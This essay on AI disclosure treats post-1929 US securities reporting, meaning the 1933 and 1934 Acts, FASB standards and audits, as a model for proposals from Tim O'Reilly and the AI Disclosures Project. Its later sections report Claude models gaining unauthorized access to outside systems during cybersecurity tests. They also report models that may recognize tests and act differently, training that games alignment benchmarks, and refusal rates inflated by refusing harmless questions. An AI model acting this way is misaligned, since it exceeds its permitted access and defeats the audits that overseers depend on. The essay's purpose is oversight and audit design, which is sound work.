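# Financial Reporting After the 1929 Crash as a Model for Standardized AI Disclosure

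## How financial reporting was standardized after 1929, and what it achieved

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must publish its finances in a common form. Accountants write most of the rules for these accounts, outside auditors check them, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the duty to report. Congress laid the foundations of this system in 1933 and 1934, after the stock market crash of October 1929 and the slump that followed. The present rule-writing board did not open until 1973, and Congress did not put auditors under public supervision until 2002. In 2023 the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed this system as a model for disclosure by AI companies.

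### What investors could learn in the 1920s

Before 1933, federal law left companies largely free to decide what to tell investors. Most states had "blue sky" laws that let officials block the sale of securities they considered unsound, and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) pressed its listed companies to publish accounts. In 1917, the Federal Reserve Board had asked the accountants' professional body, the American Institute of Accountants, to write down approved methods for preparing a balance sheet, but no company had to follow them.

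Many companies disclosed financial information before they were required to. The economist George Benston, later a leading critic of the federal system, found that outside accountants audited 82 percent of NYSE companies in 1926 and 94 percent in 1934, before compulsory annual reports began. But many accounts left out important figures. Replying to Benston as an SEC commissioner in the speech *Required Disclosure in the Stock Market*, Sommer (1973) pointed out that 38 percent of NYSE issuers had not disclosed their sales and 54 percent had not disclosed their cost of goods sold. Investors in such companies might see the profit but could not work out the margin. There was also no common rule to ensure that companies calculated profit in the same way.

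Scholars still disagree about how much harm this did. The House committee behind the 1933 Act estimated that half of the $50 billion of new securities sold in the decade after the First World War had proved worthless, but that figure includes losses from ordinary business failure and the Depression as well as fraud. The legal scholar Roberta Romano has written that there is "little tangible proof" of inadequate disclosure before the Act. *In Defense of a Federally Mandated Disclosure System* checks that view against prospectuses from the 1910s and 1920s and supports the federal mandate.

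### The two statutes

Congress chose the English approach, in which the company supplies the facts about an offering and investors judge it for themselves. Many states instead gave officials the power to judge whether an offering was fair or worth buying.

The Securities Act of 1933 applies this idea at the time of sale. A company may not sell securities to the public until it has filed a registration statement and the statement has taken effect. It must also give buyers the prospectus, which is part of the statement. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2005) lists the main contents as at least three years of balance sheets and income statements, a description of the business and its officers, the cost of issuing the securities, and the intended use of the money. A company going public today normally files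 on Form S-1. SEC staff may comment and ask for changes, and the agency can issue a stop order against a misleading statement. The SEC does not endorse the investment, so a company may legally sell shares in a very poor business if it describes the business accurately.

The prospectus is effective largely because investors can sue over it. Section 11 of the Act lets them sue the company and its underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, if material omissions cause the shares to fall below the offer price (Hanley and Hoberg, 2009). False statements carry the same liability. Investors do not have to prove intent to deceive. The company has almost no defense against a proven misstatement, but directors, underwriters and the accountants who certified the figures can avoid liability by showing that they took reasonable care. Each of them therefore has a personal reason to check the document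 before the sale.

A prospectus soon goes out of date, however, and most investors buy their shares from other investors. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers this later trading. It created the SEC, which took over the registration of new securities from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It also placed continuing duties on companies listed on an exchange, which had to register with the agency, file regular reports, send out proxy statements before shareholder votes, and report the shareholdings and trades of insiders. Proxy statements cover the qualifications of directors, executive pay, and dealings between the company and its officers.

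Companies report most of their continuing information on two forms. Form 10-K is the annual report. It contains audited accounts, a description of the business, management's discussion of the results, and risk factors, which describe what could go wrong for investors. Form 8-K covers significant events between the regular reports, such as a bankruptcy, a completed acquisition or a change of auditor. Companies must file it within four business days of most such events, and a 2023 rule added material cybersecurity incidents to the events that require it.

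Many of these duties cover only "material" facts, a term the Supreme Court defined in two cases. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a shareholder complained that a proxy statement had left out facts about how far the buyer of the company already controlled it. The lower court had asked whether a reasonable shareholder *might* consider such facts important. The Supreme Court thought this too low a standard, because managers afraid of lawsuits would bury shareholders in trivia. It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important. Put another way, the fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available.

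*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) applied the same test to fraud in the buying and selling of shares. Basic, an industrial company, had publicly denied merger talks that it was in fact holding. The Court told judges to weigh the probability of an uncertain event against its size, so even an unlikely merger can be material to a small company. It added that silence is misleading only if a company has a duty to speak. That duty arises only when a form or rule calls for the fact, or when the company has said something that is misleading without it, and not simply because the fact is material.

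### Who writes the accounting rules

Both Acts let the SEC prescribe how companies prepare their accounts, so the agency could have written the accounting rules itself. The SEC Historical Society's *The Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards* gives a practical reason it did not. Carman Blough, the SEC's chief accountant, argued that the agency had neither the time nor the resources to do so when a broad body of generally accepted principles barely existed.

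The SEC's commissioners disagreed about whether to demand new figures when they thought a company's accounting was wrong, or to accept the old ones with a note disclosing the treatment. In the SEC Historical Society's judgment, a case involving the utility Northern States Power had badly strained the second approach. In April 1938 the still-divided Commission compromised with Accounting Series Release 4. If a company used a principle that lacked "substantial authoritative support", the SEC would presume its accounts misleading, whatever the notes disclosed. If the principle had such support but the SEC disagreed with it, disclosure in the notes was enough, unless the SEC had already published a contrary view. The SEC thus left the content of the rules to the accounting profession but kept the power to overrule it.

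The American Institute of Accountants gave the job of supplying the authoritative support to its Committee on Accounting Procedure. *Accounting Standard-Setting Organizations and Earnings Relevance* (1999) treats it as the first US standard-setter, from 1939. The committee issued 51 bulletins over twenty years, but its members were part-time volunteers, and they often allowed rival methods. The Accounting Principles Board replaced it in 1959 but had limited authority. In 1962 the board told companies to spread the benefit of a new investment tax credit over the life of the equipment. Several large audit firms objected, the SEC announced that it would accept either of two methods, and in 1964 the board gave way.

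The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) took over standard-setting in 1973. Its seven members worked full time and had to cut ties with their former firms and employers. That December, the SEC declared that the FASB's standards had substantial authoritative support and that contrary practices had none, which gave a private body's rules something close to the force of law. Those rules are the core of generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). The SEC kept the power to overrule the FASB, however. When the FASB chose a single method of accounting for oil and gas exploration in 1977, smaller producers protested, and the SEC allowed a second method the following year.

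### Audit and enforcement

The 1933 Act required an independent accountant to certify the financial statements in a registration statement, and the SEC applied the same requirement to annual reports under the 1934 Act. This raised the question of who counts as independent. The SEC addressed this question in May 1937, in the second opinion in its series of accounting releases (SEC, 1956).

Auditors' duties were less settled. In December 1938 investigators discovered that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented about $19 million of its $87 million in assets, mostly goods in warehouses and debts owed by customers. Its auditors had not visited the warehouses or written to the customers, and accepted practice did not require them to. In 1939 the profession made both steps standard.

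For six decades afterwards, accountants wrote their own auditing standards and largely policed their own firms. After accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 ended that arrangement. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers and inspects audit firms, writes auditing standards and disciplines offenders under the SEC's supervision. The Act also barred auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit, and funded the FASB through a compulsory fee on public companies instead of private contributions. Companies still pay their own auditors, an old weakness that the Act left in place.

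The SEC enforces the disclosure rules by reviewing filings, and it can ask for corrections or sue companies and individuals. It refers criminal cases to the Justice Department, and shareholders bring their own suits under both Acts. Sommer thought that much of the rules' effect came before any enforcement and out of public view, when managers dropped a questionable deal with an insider because they would have had to disclose it.

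### Whether mandatory disclosure worked

Economists did not seriously test whether the system helped investors until it was thirty years old. Stigler (1964), in *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets*, compared new industrial stocks issued in 1923–28, before the SEC existed, with those issued in 1949–55. He followed each stock's price for five years and divided it by the movement of the whole market, so a score of 82 meant the buyer had done 18 percent worse than the market. After one year, the average common stock scored 81.9 in the earlier period and 81.6 in the later one. The later issues did significantly better in the third and fourth years, but Stigler attributed this mainly to the stocks of 1928, which made up a third of his earlier sample and were issued just before the Depression. He doubted that the SEC had saved buyers of new issues any money after its costs, and guessed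 that registration might cost as much as 5 percent of an issue's value.

The economists Irwin Friend and Edward Herman corrected errors in Stigler's arithmetic and found that the later issues did better on average in all five years. Seligman, a historian of the SEC, reports that Stigler's own recalculation gave the same result for four of the five years, though some of the margins were not statistically significant. Seligman also faults Stigler for ignoring dividends and for not matching stocks by their sensitivity to the market. Counting dividends may help Stigler's case, however, because his small sample suggested that they made up more of the return in the 1920s.

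Stigler played down his most striking result. The standard deviation of first-year results fell from 43.7 to 23.9, so buyers in the 1950s met far fewer extreme outcomes. He attributed the drop to young companies leaving the market. Companies less than three years old made 38 of 53 common stock issues in 1923–27 but only 6 of 26 in 1949–54. Friend and Herman replied that disclosure had caused this change, because investors who could see the risks had become less willing to buy risky issues. The figures fit both explanations. According to an FTC study, state regulators also seem to have tightened their own standards after the Depression, so they may have kept some risky issues off the market.

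*The Effect of the 1933 Securities Act on Investor Information* (Simon, 1989) uses the spread of returns to measure how badly investors misjudge a new issue. Simon accounted for whether the company had sold stock before and whether a third party had appraised the issue, and expected the Act to matter most where information had been hardest to get. The spread was significantly lower after the Act. But where information had been easy to get, investors seem to have had reasonable expectations even without the law.

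Her second finding suggests why average returns are a poor test. If investors know that managers of secretive companies tend to take profits for themselves, they will pay less for the shares, and at that lower price they can still earn a normal return. A law that stops the abuse would leave later buyers' returns roughly unchanged, but the price of existing shares would jump once, when investors learn that the law is coming. Greenstone and colleagues based their study on this reasoning, which they took from a model by Andrei Shleifer and Daniel Wolfenzon.

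The disagreement also concerns which companies to compare. Benston's 1973 study improved on Stigler's by comparing companies over the same years. He separated NYSE companies that had disclosed their sales before 1934 from those that had not, and reasoned that the Act should have changed share prices mainly in the second group. He found no meaningful difference. In a separate test of reports from the 1960s, he found that the published figures had little effect on prices. Sommer answered that investors already know a company's earnings weeks before it files its 10-K, and that managers announce them honestly partly because the coming filing carries legal liability. This explanation is plausible, but it would also make the benefit hard to detect with any test of price movements around filing dates.

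Later studies of the 1934 Act have been more favorable. Zhao, Li and Xu (2026), in *Does Securities Regulation Matter?*, also compared NYSE companies with good and bad records of voluntary disclosure, but they assessed disclosure practices broadly, whereas Benston relied on one item. After the Act, share prices steadied significantly more at the poor disclosers than at the good ones, and the poor disclosers' shares also became easier to trade. Binz and Graham found that earnings became more informative after the Act, most of all at companies that had previously withheld disclosure, and that the gain was larger where enforcement was stronger.

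The best test of the four duties came from companies that the 1934 Act had exempted from them. These companies traded "over the counter", through dealers rather than on exchanges, and had made no substantial public offering since 1936. The SEC examined a sample of over-the-counter companies in 1962 and found that more than a quarter had issued no financial report that year. When the companies asked shareholders to elect directors, 73 percent of the requests did not name the candidates. In 1964 Congress extended the duties to over-the-counter companies with at least $1 million in assets and, at first, at least 750 shareholders.

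Greenstone and colleagues collected weekly prices for 1,196 of these companies from old issues of the financial newspaper *Barron's*. They compared companies that went from no duties to all four with NYSE and American Stock Exchange companies of similar size and valuation, for which the law changed nothing. Between January 1963, before Congress took up the bill, and November 1965, when the last companies had registered, the newly covered companies outperformed the comparison group by 11.5 to 22.1 percent. Their shares also rose about 3.5 percent in the weeks around the news that each had begun to comply. Because those dates varied by company, a general market movement is an unlikely explanation. Over the following year, when nothing new about the law emerged, the newly covered companies no longer outperformed.

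The result has two weaknesses. The larger estimate depends on standard adjustments for risk, and without them the difference from the exchange-listed companies is not statistically significant, although the 3.5 percent finding does not have this problem. It is also unclear how much of the shareholders' gain came at the expense of insiders, and to the extent that it did, society as a whole gained less than the share prices suggest. Still, this is much stronger evidence than a comparison of two decades, and it points to real benefits for investors in companies that had disclosed little.

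The benefits do not extend to companies of every size. In 1999 regulators imposed the same duties on companies on the OTC Bulletin Board, a market for very small stocks. Greenstone and colleagues cite a study by Brian Bushee and Christian Leuz, which found that a large share of these companies left the market rather than comply, and that the decision to leave was associated with a 6 to 25 percent fall in their market value. In 2005 dollars, the average company in that study was worth about $9 million, compared with about $280 million for the companies that took on all four duties in 1964.

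## O'Reilly's proposal and the AI Disclosures Project

Tim O'Reilly runs O'Reilly Media, a publisher of technical books and courses. He wrote *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand* in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and shortly after the nonprofit Future of Life Institute called for a pause in advanced AI research. O'Reilly's list of his writings, *AI, Algorithms, Antitrust, and the Economy*, dates the essay April 14, but his company's site gives June 15.

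### From accounting rules to AI metrics

By then, dozens of organizations had published AI principles such as "Avoid unfair bias", but O'Reilly complained that these gave little guidance on what to report. They did not require companies to explain, for example, when they collect images of faces from surveillance cameras or what they do if their software is less accurate for some skin colors. Information came out haphazardly through research papers, earnings calls and whistleblowers, so outsiders could hardly compare one year's practice with another's.

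O'Reilly compared this to requiring companies to report their "true financial condition" and letting them decide what that meant. In finance, the FASB defines it in detail. He wanted similar institutions for AI: an independent body to set what he called "Generally Accepted AI Principles", agencies to enforce them, and auditors with enough access to test what companies disclose.

O'Reilly looked to the origins of accounting for the content of the rules. Medieval merchants kept accounts to manage their own trading ventures, and standard-setters much later formalized what businesses were already doing. AI companies likewise have their own ways to control their systems. They train models on human feedback to discourage hate speech and bias, attack their own systems to find weaknesses ("red teaming"), filter output, and collect large amounts of data on how people use the product. O'Reilly proposed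 that the companies first agree on a set of operating metrics and report them regularly to regulators and the public. As best practices emerged, regulators would make them compulsory. He feared that regulators who started without this knowledge would "hallucinate" rules that sounded plausible but did not work.

The history supports only part of this argument. Accountants drew on merchants' bookkeeping, but that bookkeeping did not make companies comparable. In the 1920s, large American companies kept books and usually had auditors, yet many still did not disclose their sales figures. A number that helps a manager run one business may be useless for comparing that business with another. O'Reilly's plan would make disclosure mandatory, but only after the companies have agreed on what to measure.

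He also departed from the financial model in several ways. Regular financial reporting is required mostly of public companies, but he thought AI disclosure should probably extend to much smaller ones. He did not want to wait for quarterly and annual reports, and endorsed a proposal by the AI safety researcher Heather Frase for a public ledger of incidents involving language models. He also suggested that outside laboratories might test AI products, as Underwriters Laboratories does for electrical devices. Its certification is voluntary, but many manufacturers get it because buyers trust it. Unlike a financial auditor, who checks a company's figures, a laboratory examines the product itself and can find faults the company never measured.

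O'Reilly made an exception for irreversible decisions, which he called "one way" doors, a term he took from Amazon founder Jeff Bezos. His example was small language models that run on a laptop, because they could spread beyond anyone's control. Such cases might need rules imposed from outside the industry before the industry adopts such practices itself.

The essay also reports the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's point that harms to society as a whole need broader and longer-term measurement than companies usually carry out. O'Reilly answered that such harms are hard to foresee, and that pausing the assembly line in 1908 would not have revealed what mass production would do to society. This is a fair argument against a pause, but it does not resolve the problem Narayanan raised. A reporting system built from companies' internal metrics will be weakest on the harms they have no business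 reason to measure.

O'Reilly's assumption that AI systems, for the time being, "do what they are told" has a related weakness. It implies that the public mainly needs to know what companies tell their systems to do. But if a model misbehaves in a way its developer has not noticed, the developer's metrics will not show it, and outside testing would be essential. O'Reilly said only that such testing "might also be worthwhile".

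### The earlier research on digital platforms

O'Reilly had already made a similar argument about Google, Amazon and other digital platforms. At University College London (UCL), where he was a visiting professor, he worked with the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Ilan Strauss on "algorithmic rents". These are profits that a platform extracts from its users, suppliers and advertisers by controlling what users see. Their paper *Algorithmic Attention Rents* called for platforms to disclose the operating metrics they use to allocate attention.

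In 2021, the three and Josh Ryan-Collins, also at UCL, wrote a report on the annual 10-K. Mazzucato and Strauss summarized it for newspapers in *Big Tech must stop hiding*, which the Gulf Times carried. Google's parent, Alphabet, had at least nine products with more than a billion monthly users each, but its 10-K gave only a combined advertising category and a few figures for YouTube and Google Cloud. Apple divided its results by region, so it did not have to publish its App Store profits. Accounting rules call for separate figures on any business segment that makes up 10 percent of a company's revenue, profit or assets. But companies have wide discretion in defining their segments, and at the largest companies a product with $20 billion in sales can fall below the threshold.

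The report proposed that companies disclose detailed financial figures for every product with at least $5 billion in annual revenue, and operating figures for every product above a set number of monthly users. Mazzucato and Strauss argued that this would not burden the companies, which already used such data to judge their products. O'Reilly's AI essay uses the same reasoning.

Mazzucato, Strauss and colleagues (2023), in *Regulating Big Tech*, developed the plan into four kinds of disclosure: internal operating metrics, free products, product-by-product results, and how a platform makes money from data and attention. The last, which the article calls "monetization" processes, matters because many platforms serve one group for free and earn their money from another. An income statement shows what advertisers paid a search company, but not how the company turned the attention of its free users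 into that revenue. A policy brief from the UCL Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose therefore called for information on the paying side, the free side and the process that connects them.

Mazzucato was the principal investigator on the grant that funded the later part of this research, from 2022 to 2024, according to Strauss's curriculum vitae (2026). In July 2024 the Social Science Research Council, a nonprofit research organization in New York, launched the AI Disclosures Project under O'Reilly and Strauss to develop best practices for what companies disclose about their AI models. The Council's staff page lists the two men as co-directors and mentions Mazzucato only in connection with the earlier work.

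### Registration and regulatory markets

By then O'Reilly had also backed a more modest first step, a national registry. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) argued that governments did not even know who was building the most powerful systems. Gillian Hadfield is a scholar of law and technology. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which published the piece.

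Under their plan, developers would have to register any generative model above a size and capability threshold set near or slightly above the level of OpenAI's GPT-4. They would describe the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model or the data files. Deceptive or inadequate entries would bring penalties, including removal from the registry. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, which would give customers a reason to ask for proof of registration.

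The plan resembles the registration of securities under the 1933 Act, but it also binds the buyer. A registration statement is public so that investors can judge the offering, whereas the government would keep the AI registry's contents confidential to protect trade secrets. A threshold at the level of GPT-4 would also have excluded most of the smaller companies that O'Reilly wanted to cover. The registry is therefore better understood as a way to find out who should report than as the reporting system itself. Hadfield and colleagues presented it as a foundation for later rules, and it need not have imposed any other substantive duties at first. Cuéllar and O'Reilly later collaborated on *AI Model Registries* (2024), which recommends that national governments keep such a database of frontier models.

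O'Reilly expected people outside government to do most of the checking. He borrowed the term "regulatory markets" from Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. In their proposal, governments set the required outcomes and license private regulators, and companies must buy oversight from one of these regulators. O'Reilly uses the term more loosely in an essay that the project republished as *One Year Later* (2025). He writes that once the law required standard accounts, auditors verified them, investors used them to decide what to buy or bet against, and banks asked for them before lending. He suspects that this kind of scrutiny would achieve more than a central AI auditing agency.

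Investors study financial accounts because mistakes cost them money. AI disclosures may not get the same scrutiny, because the people harmed by a biased or unsafe model may own no shares in the developer and may never have chosen its product. Investors could therefore examine an AI company's revenue much more closely than its safety record. Business customers and insurers have a stronger reason to care about failures, but only about those that could hurt their own business.

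### The turn to telemetry and protocols

The project originally planned to collect best practices from leading AI companies and write standards later. According to an August 2025 foreword to O'Reilly's republished essay, the project had struggled to find a standard language for such a new technology and "didn't get very far initially". It still believed in the accounting model but had begun to look for disclosures inside the software.

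One possible source of data for disclosures was telemetry, the logs and measurements that software produces automatically as it runs. Companies already monitor these records on internal dashboards to keep their services fast, secure and profitable. Asimov's Addendum (2025), the project's newsletter, suggested that a company could meet the monitoring duty in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI by opening part of its telemetry through a secure connection with limited visibility. OpenTelemetry, a shared standard for such records, could help auditors compare systems. In its *Year One* review, the project said it would study how governments could use this data for confidential third-party audits.

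This would spare companies from producing a new set of records, but two companies can store their logs in the same format and still disagree about which outputs count as harmful.

The project also turned to protocols, the shared rules by which programs communicate. *Protocols and Power* (Strauss, 2025) quotes O'Reilly's argument that every networking protocol is also "a system of disclosures". To work together, programs must supply certain information in a form that other programs can read. A protocol could therefore also require information that outsiders need.

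For example, the project has studied AI search tools, which may read many web pages to answer a question and credit only a few. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) found that models answering the same question added between 0.19 and 0.45 citations for each additional page visited, depending on the model. The paper proposes standardizing two telemetry fields: a hash of each document (a short code computed from its text) and a score for its relevance. A publisher could compute the hash of its own article and look for it in the tool's record of an answer. If the hash was there, the publisher would know that the tool had retrieved the article, how relevant the tool had rated it, and whether the answer had cited it.

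Such a disclosure would arrive with every answer instead of once a year, and a program could check it. But the company would still write the record and could leave pages out. The paper found OpenAI's GPT-4o models hard to audit because the company seemed to filter their search logs more strictly. Someone independent would have to confirm the logs were complete, just as auditors had to start visiting warehouses after the McKesson & Robbins fraud.

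Much of the project's recent work concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created to standardize how AI applications request data and actions from other services. In July 2025, *Protocols and Power* counted more than 5,000 MCP servers, the programs that make services available through MCP. The project values MCP mainly because it makes switching between AI providers easier. But the owner of each service still decides what to share, and Strauss and his co-authors concede that open protocols for email and the web did not stop Google from dominating both. Rosenblat, Strauss and colleagues (2025), in *MCP in Practice*, therefore asked that widely used servers publish their usage, the requests they refuse, their limits on traffic and the other services they depend on. Their request for a conventional reporting rule suggests that protocols cannot replace such rules.

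The project's purpose has changed along with its method. By 2026 its website, *Open, Participatory, Governable AI Markets*, was mostly about competition and payment for people whose work AI systems use. So was *Missing Mechanisms for the Future Human+AI Economy* (2026), a meeting of about twenty experts that the project held in Italy that spring. These are worthwhile aims, but a protocol that lets rival products connect does not give regulators data on how often those products cause harm. The project has not abandoned corporate reporting, however. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, October 2025) proposed covering AI in companies' existing SEC filings.

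### Stock options and the risk of capture

One objection to O'Reilly's plan is that AI companies would help write the rules that bind them, and would choose rules that suit them. The long accounting dispute over stock options is a good test of this danger.

A stock option lets an employee buy shares later at a price fixed now. Under a 1972 accounting rule, companies generally recorded an expense only if that price was below the market price on the day they granted the option. Most set the two prices equal and recorded no expense, although the options were valuable to employees. In June 1993 the FASB proposed that companies estimate the value of the options and deduct it from profits.

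Technology companies, which relied heavily on options to pay their staff, campaigned against the proposal, and the largest audit firms also opposed it. In May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a nonbinding resolution urging the FASB to drop it. Senator Joseph Lieberman also introduced a bill that would have required the SEC to approve each new accounting standard, which threatened the board's independence. The FASB gave way, and its 1995 standard encouraged companies to deduct the cost of options but let them show the effect in the notes to their accounts instead. Almost all chose the notes. Arthur Levitt, the SEC chairman, had advised the board to retreat and later called that his greatest mistake in office.

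The scandals at Enron and WorldCom revived the issue, and hundreds of companies began to deduct the cost of stock options from earnings voluntarily. In July 2004 the House of Representatives voted to limit the deduction largely to options held by a company's five highest-paid executives, but the Senate did not take up the bill. That December the FASB required companies to deduct the full cost.

Industry pressure had delayed the rule by more than a decade. The case also raises a problem for O'Reilly's method of basing standards on existing practice. Most companies did not treat options as an expense in their own accounts, so such a standard would have left the cost out. AI companies could likewise omit a harm from their metrics because counting it would make the product look worse.

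The best reply to the charge of capture is that the private board proposed the rule against the wishes of both the companies and their auditors, and retreated when elected politicians and the SEC's chairman took the industry's side. A government agency writing the rules itself would have faced the same politicians and been less independent of them. The 1995 compromise still put the figures in the notes, where investors could find them before the law required the deduction. By the time the board tried again, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had ended its dependence on private contributions.

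This reply supports a board with full-time members, secure funding and the power to reject what companies suggest, but not the first step of O'Reilly's plan, in which the companies work out the metrics together. He also calls for an independent standards body, but in his later essay he expects AI auditors to establish it only "eventually". The risk of capture is greatest before then, because the first metrics will shape what companies build their systems to record and what they can later say is too costly to change.

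## Whether AI operating metrics can be standardized and audited

In December 2025, while Anthropic was exploring an initial public offering, the AI Disclosures Project published a list of operating metrics it hoped the company would report in *Our Anthropic IPO Christmas Wishlist* (2025). The project asked how many developers and businesses use the models each month, how often outside software calls the models, and how usage divides between models and countries. It also asked for refusal rates, jailbreak attempts (users' efforts to get around a model's safeguards), incidents of harmful output, scores on performance tests, and uptime. Finally, it wanted Anthropic to explain what it optimizes its models for in the later stages of training. The project thinks investors should know if Anthropic trained its Claude models to prolong conversations because longer ones bring in more revenue.

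The project based its argument on the rules for segment reporting, which also let Apple leave out its App Store profits. A 1976 FASB standard required companies to divide their results by industry and region, but many combined unlike businesses. In 1997 FASB switched to a "management approach", under which companies report the segments their managers use to allocate money and judge performance. The project wants AI companies to publish the operating metrics they use for the same purposes.

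This would keep costs down but do less to make companies comparable, because companies that organize themselves differently will report different segments, and each may measure a segment's profit in its own way. Investors can tolerate this because companies must reconcile the segment figures with the totals in their GAAP accounts, but AI metrics have no such totals to be reconciled with.

### What makes accounts comparable

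Formal reporting differs from other corporate communication in its consistency, comparability, faithful representation and verifiability, according to *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025), a brief from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies and civil society groups. Financial accounts get these qualities from a common unit, rules for what to include, totals that must reconcile, and records an auditor can check.

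Accountants can add the value of a factory to a bank balance because both are measured in money. AI operating metrics have no common unit, so nobody can add refusals to harmful outputs in the same way, and even a single metric can be reported per message, per conversation or per user. A count of harmful outputs may also give an insult the same weight as instructions for making a pathogen. Uptime is the easiest of these metrics to standardize, although companies would still have to agree on whether a very slow service counts as down.

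GAAP has detailed rules for when a sale becomes revenue. AI companies would need similar rules for whether a partial answer with a warning counts as a refusal, and whether a strange question counts as a jailbreak attempt or curiosity. Even user counts can be disputed, as when Elon Musk argued that fake accounts had inflated Twitter's.

Auditors catch many errors in financial accounts by reconciling cash with the bank's records and customer debts with what customers say they owe. They could check AI usage figures in a similar way, since AI companies bill for much of this usage and their customers also keep records. But this method would miss harmful outputs that nobody noticed, because no second record of them exists.

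Telemetry gives an auditor plenty of records, but recounting the incidents a company has found is much easier than establishing that it found them all. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some relevant transcripts, which Anthropic staff found in August while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The count rose because Anthropic searched more thoroughly, partly because an outside organization was about to see the records.

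The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic reviewed the unfiltered conversations, found no clearly concerning misuse, and corrected its February risk report. The correction resembles a restatement of accounts, which a public company must announce on Form 8-K.

The description of what training optimizes for is not a number, but an auditor could still compare it with the instructions and scoring programs that the company used in training. This comparison would show whether the company had described its training honestly, but not what the model had learned from it.

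### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, two companies run identical AI services. Each service handles 10 million conversations containing 80 million messages in total, and produces 4,000 harmful outputs, each in a separate conversation. The companies differ only in how they detect and report those outputs.

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual harmful outputs | 4,000 | 4,000 |
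| Share detected | 50% | 90% |
| Number detected | 2,000 | 3,600 |
| Divided by | 80 million messages | 10 million conversations |
| Published rate | 0.0025% | 0.036% |

Service B looks 14 times worse even though it has the better detector. If both services reported harm per conversation, Service A's rate would be 0.02 percent and most of the gap would disappear. Service B would still look 1.8 times worse because it finds more of the harm.

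To remove the rest of the gap, a standard would have to require companies to report how much their detectors miss. An auditor could plant known harmful outputs among the transcripts and measure the share the detector catches. Dividing each service's count by that share gives the correct figure of 4,000 for both services (2,000 divided by 50 percent and 3,600 divided by 90 percent). This method works only if the planted cases resemble the real ones, which is hard to ensure for harms that nobody has thought of.

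The auditor could instead read conversations at random, but only one in 2,500 contains a harmful output. A sample of 10,000 would turn up about four, and the number could easily be two or seven by chance. To find about 100, the auditor would have to read 250,000 conversations. An AI model could do most of the reading, but then the audit would depend on another imperfect detector.

### Real measurements that do not match

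An AI model's test score can depend on how the test is set up. ARC Prize, which runs the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, verified a score of 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent in the standard one. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes both results. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent in the standard setup. OpenAI therefore appears to be ahead if a reader sees only its higher score, but behind if both companies are compared in the standard setup. The SEC addresses a similar problem by requiring a company that publishes its own version of its earnings in a filing to give the GAAP figure at least equal prominence. A disclosure standard for AI could require the same prominence for scores from the standard setup.

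The companies' reports on how AI affects their own research are harder to compare. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed unaided 46 percent of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. Google DeepMind looked at its overall progress and reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. These results do not show that OpenAI is ahead, because agents can get much better at individual tasks while a company's overall progress speeds up very little.

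Estimates within a single company can differ just as widely. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that its best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. Most of the METR team that studied the company judged that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's main calculation, based on a combined score from many tests, put the rate of improvement at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. An auditor could confirm every score behind such an estimate and still not know which assumption was right.

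The Foundation Model Transparency Index tries to put companies on a common scale by scoring what they disclose about their main models. In the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Stanford University (2025) describes three groups among the 13 companies, with scores of around 75, 35 and 15, and IBM at the top. Meta fell from 60 to 31. But Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the researchers had revised their criteria for the first time and added companies, so the two averages are not fully comparable. The Index is useful for finding gaps in disclosure, especially about training data and computing power. However, because it rewards disclosure, a developer could score well by describing an unsafe model in detail.

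### Gaming, trade secrets and rare events

Once outsiders judge a company by a number, its managers have a reason to improve that number in the easiest way. They could report fewer harmful outputs by narrowing the definition of harm or weakening the detector. If regulators rewarded a high refusal rate, companies could raise it by refusing harmless medical questions. A partial remedy is to test every model on the same prompts and publish both how often it refuses harmless requests and how often it complies with dangerous ones, because a crude change that improves one rate will usually worsen the other.

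But a developer can also train a model to do well on the tests. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as intended, but that outsiders can hardly tell whether training just taught the models to game them. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists as one limitation that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it, whereas inventory stays the same when a financial auditor counts it.

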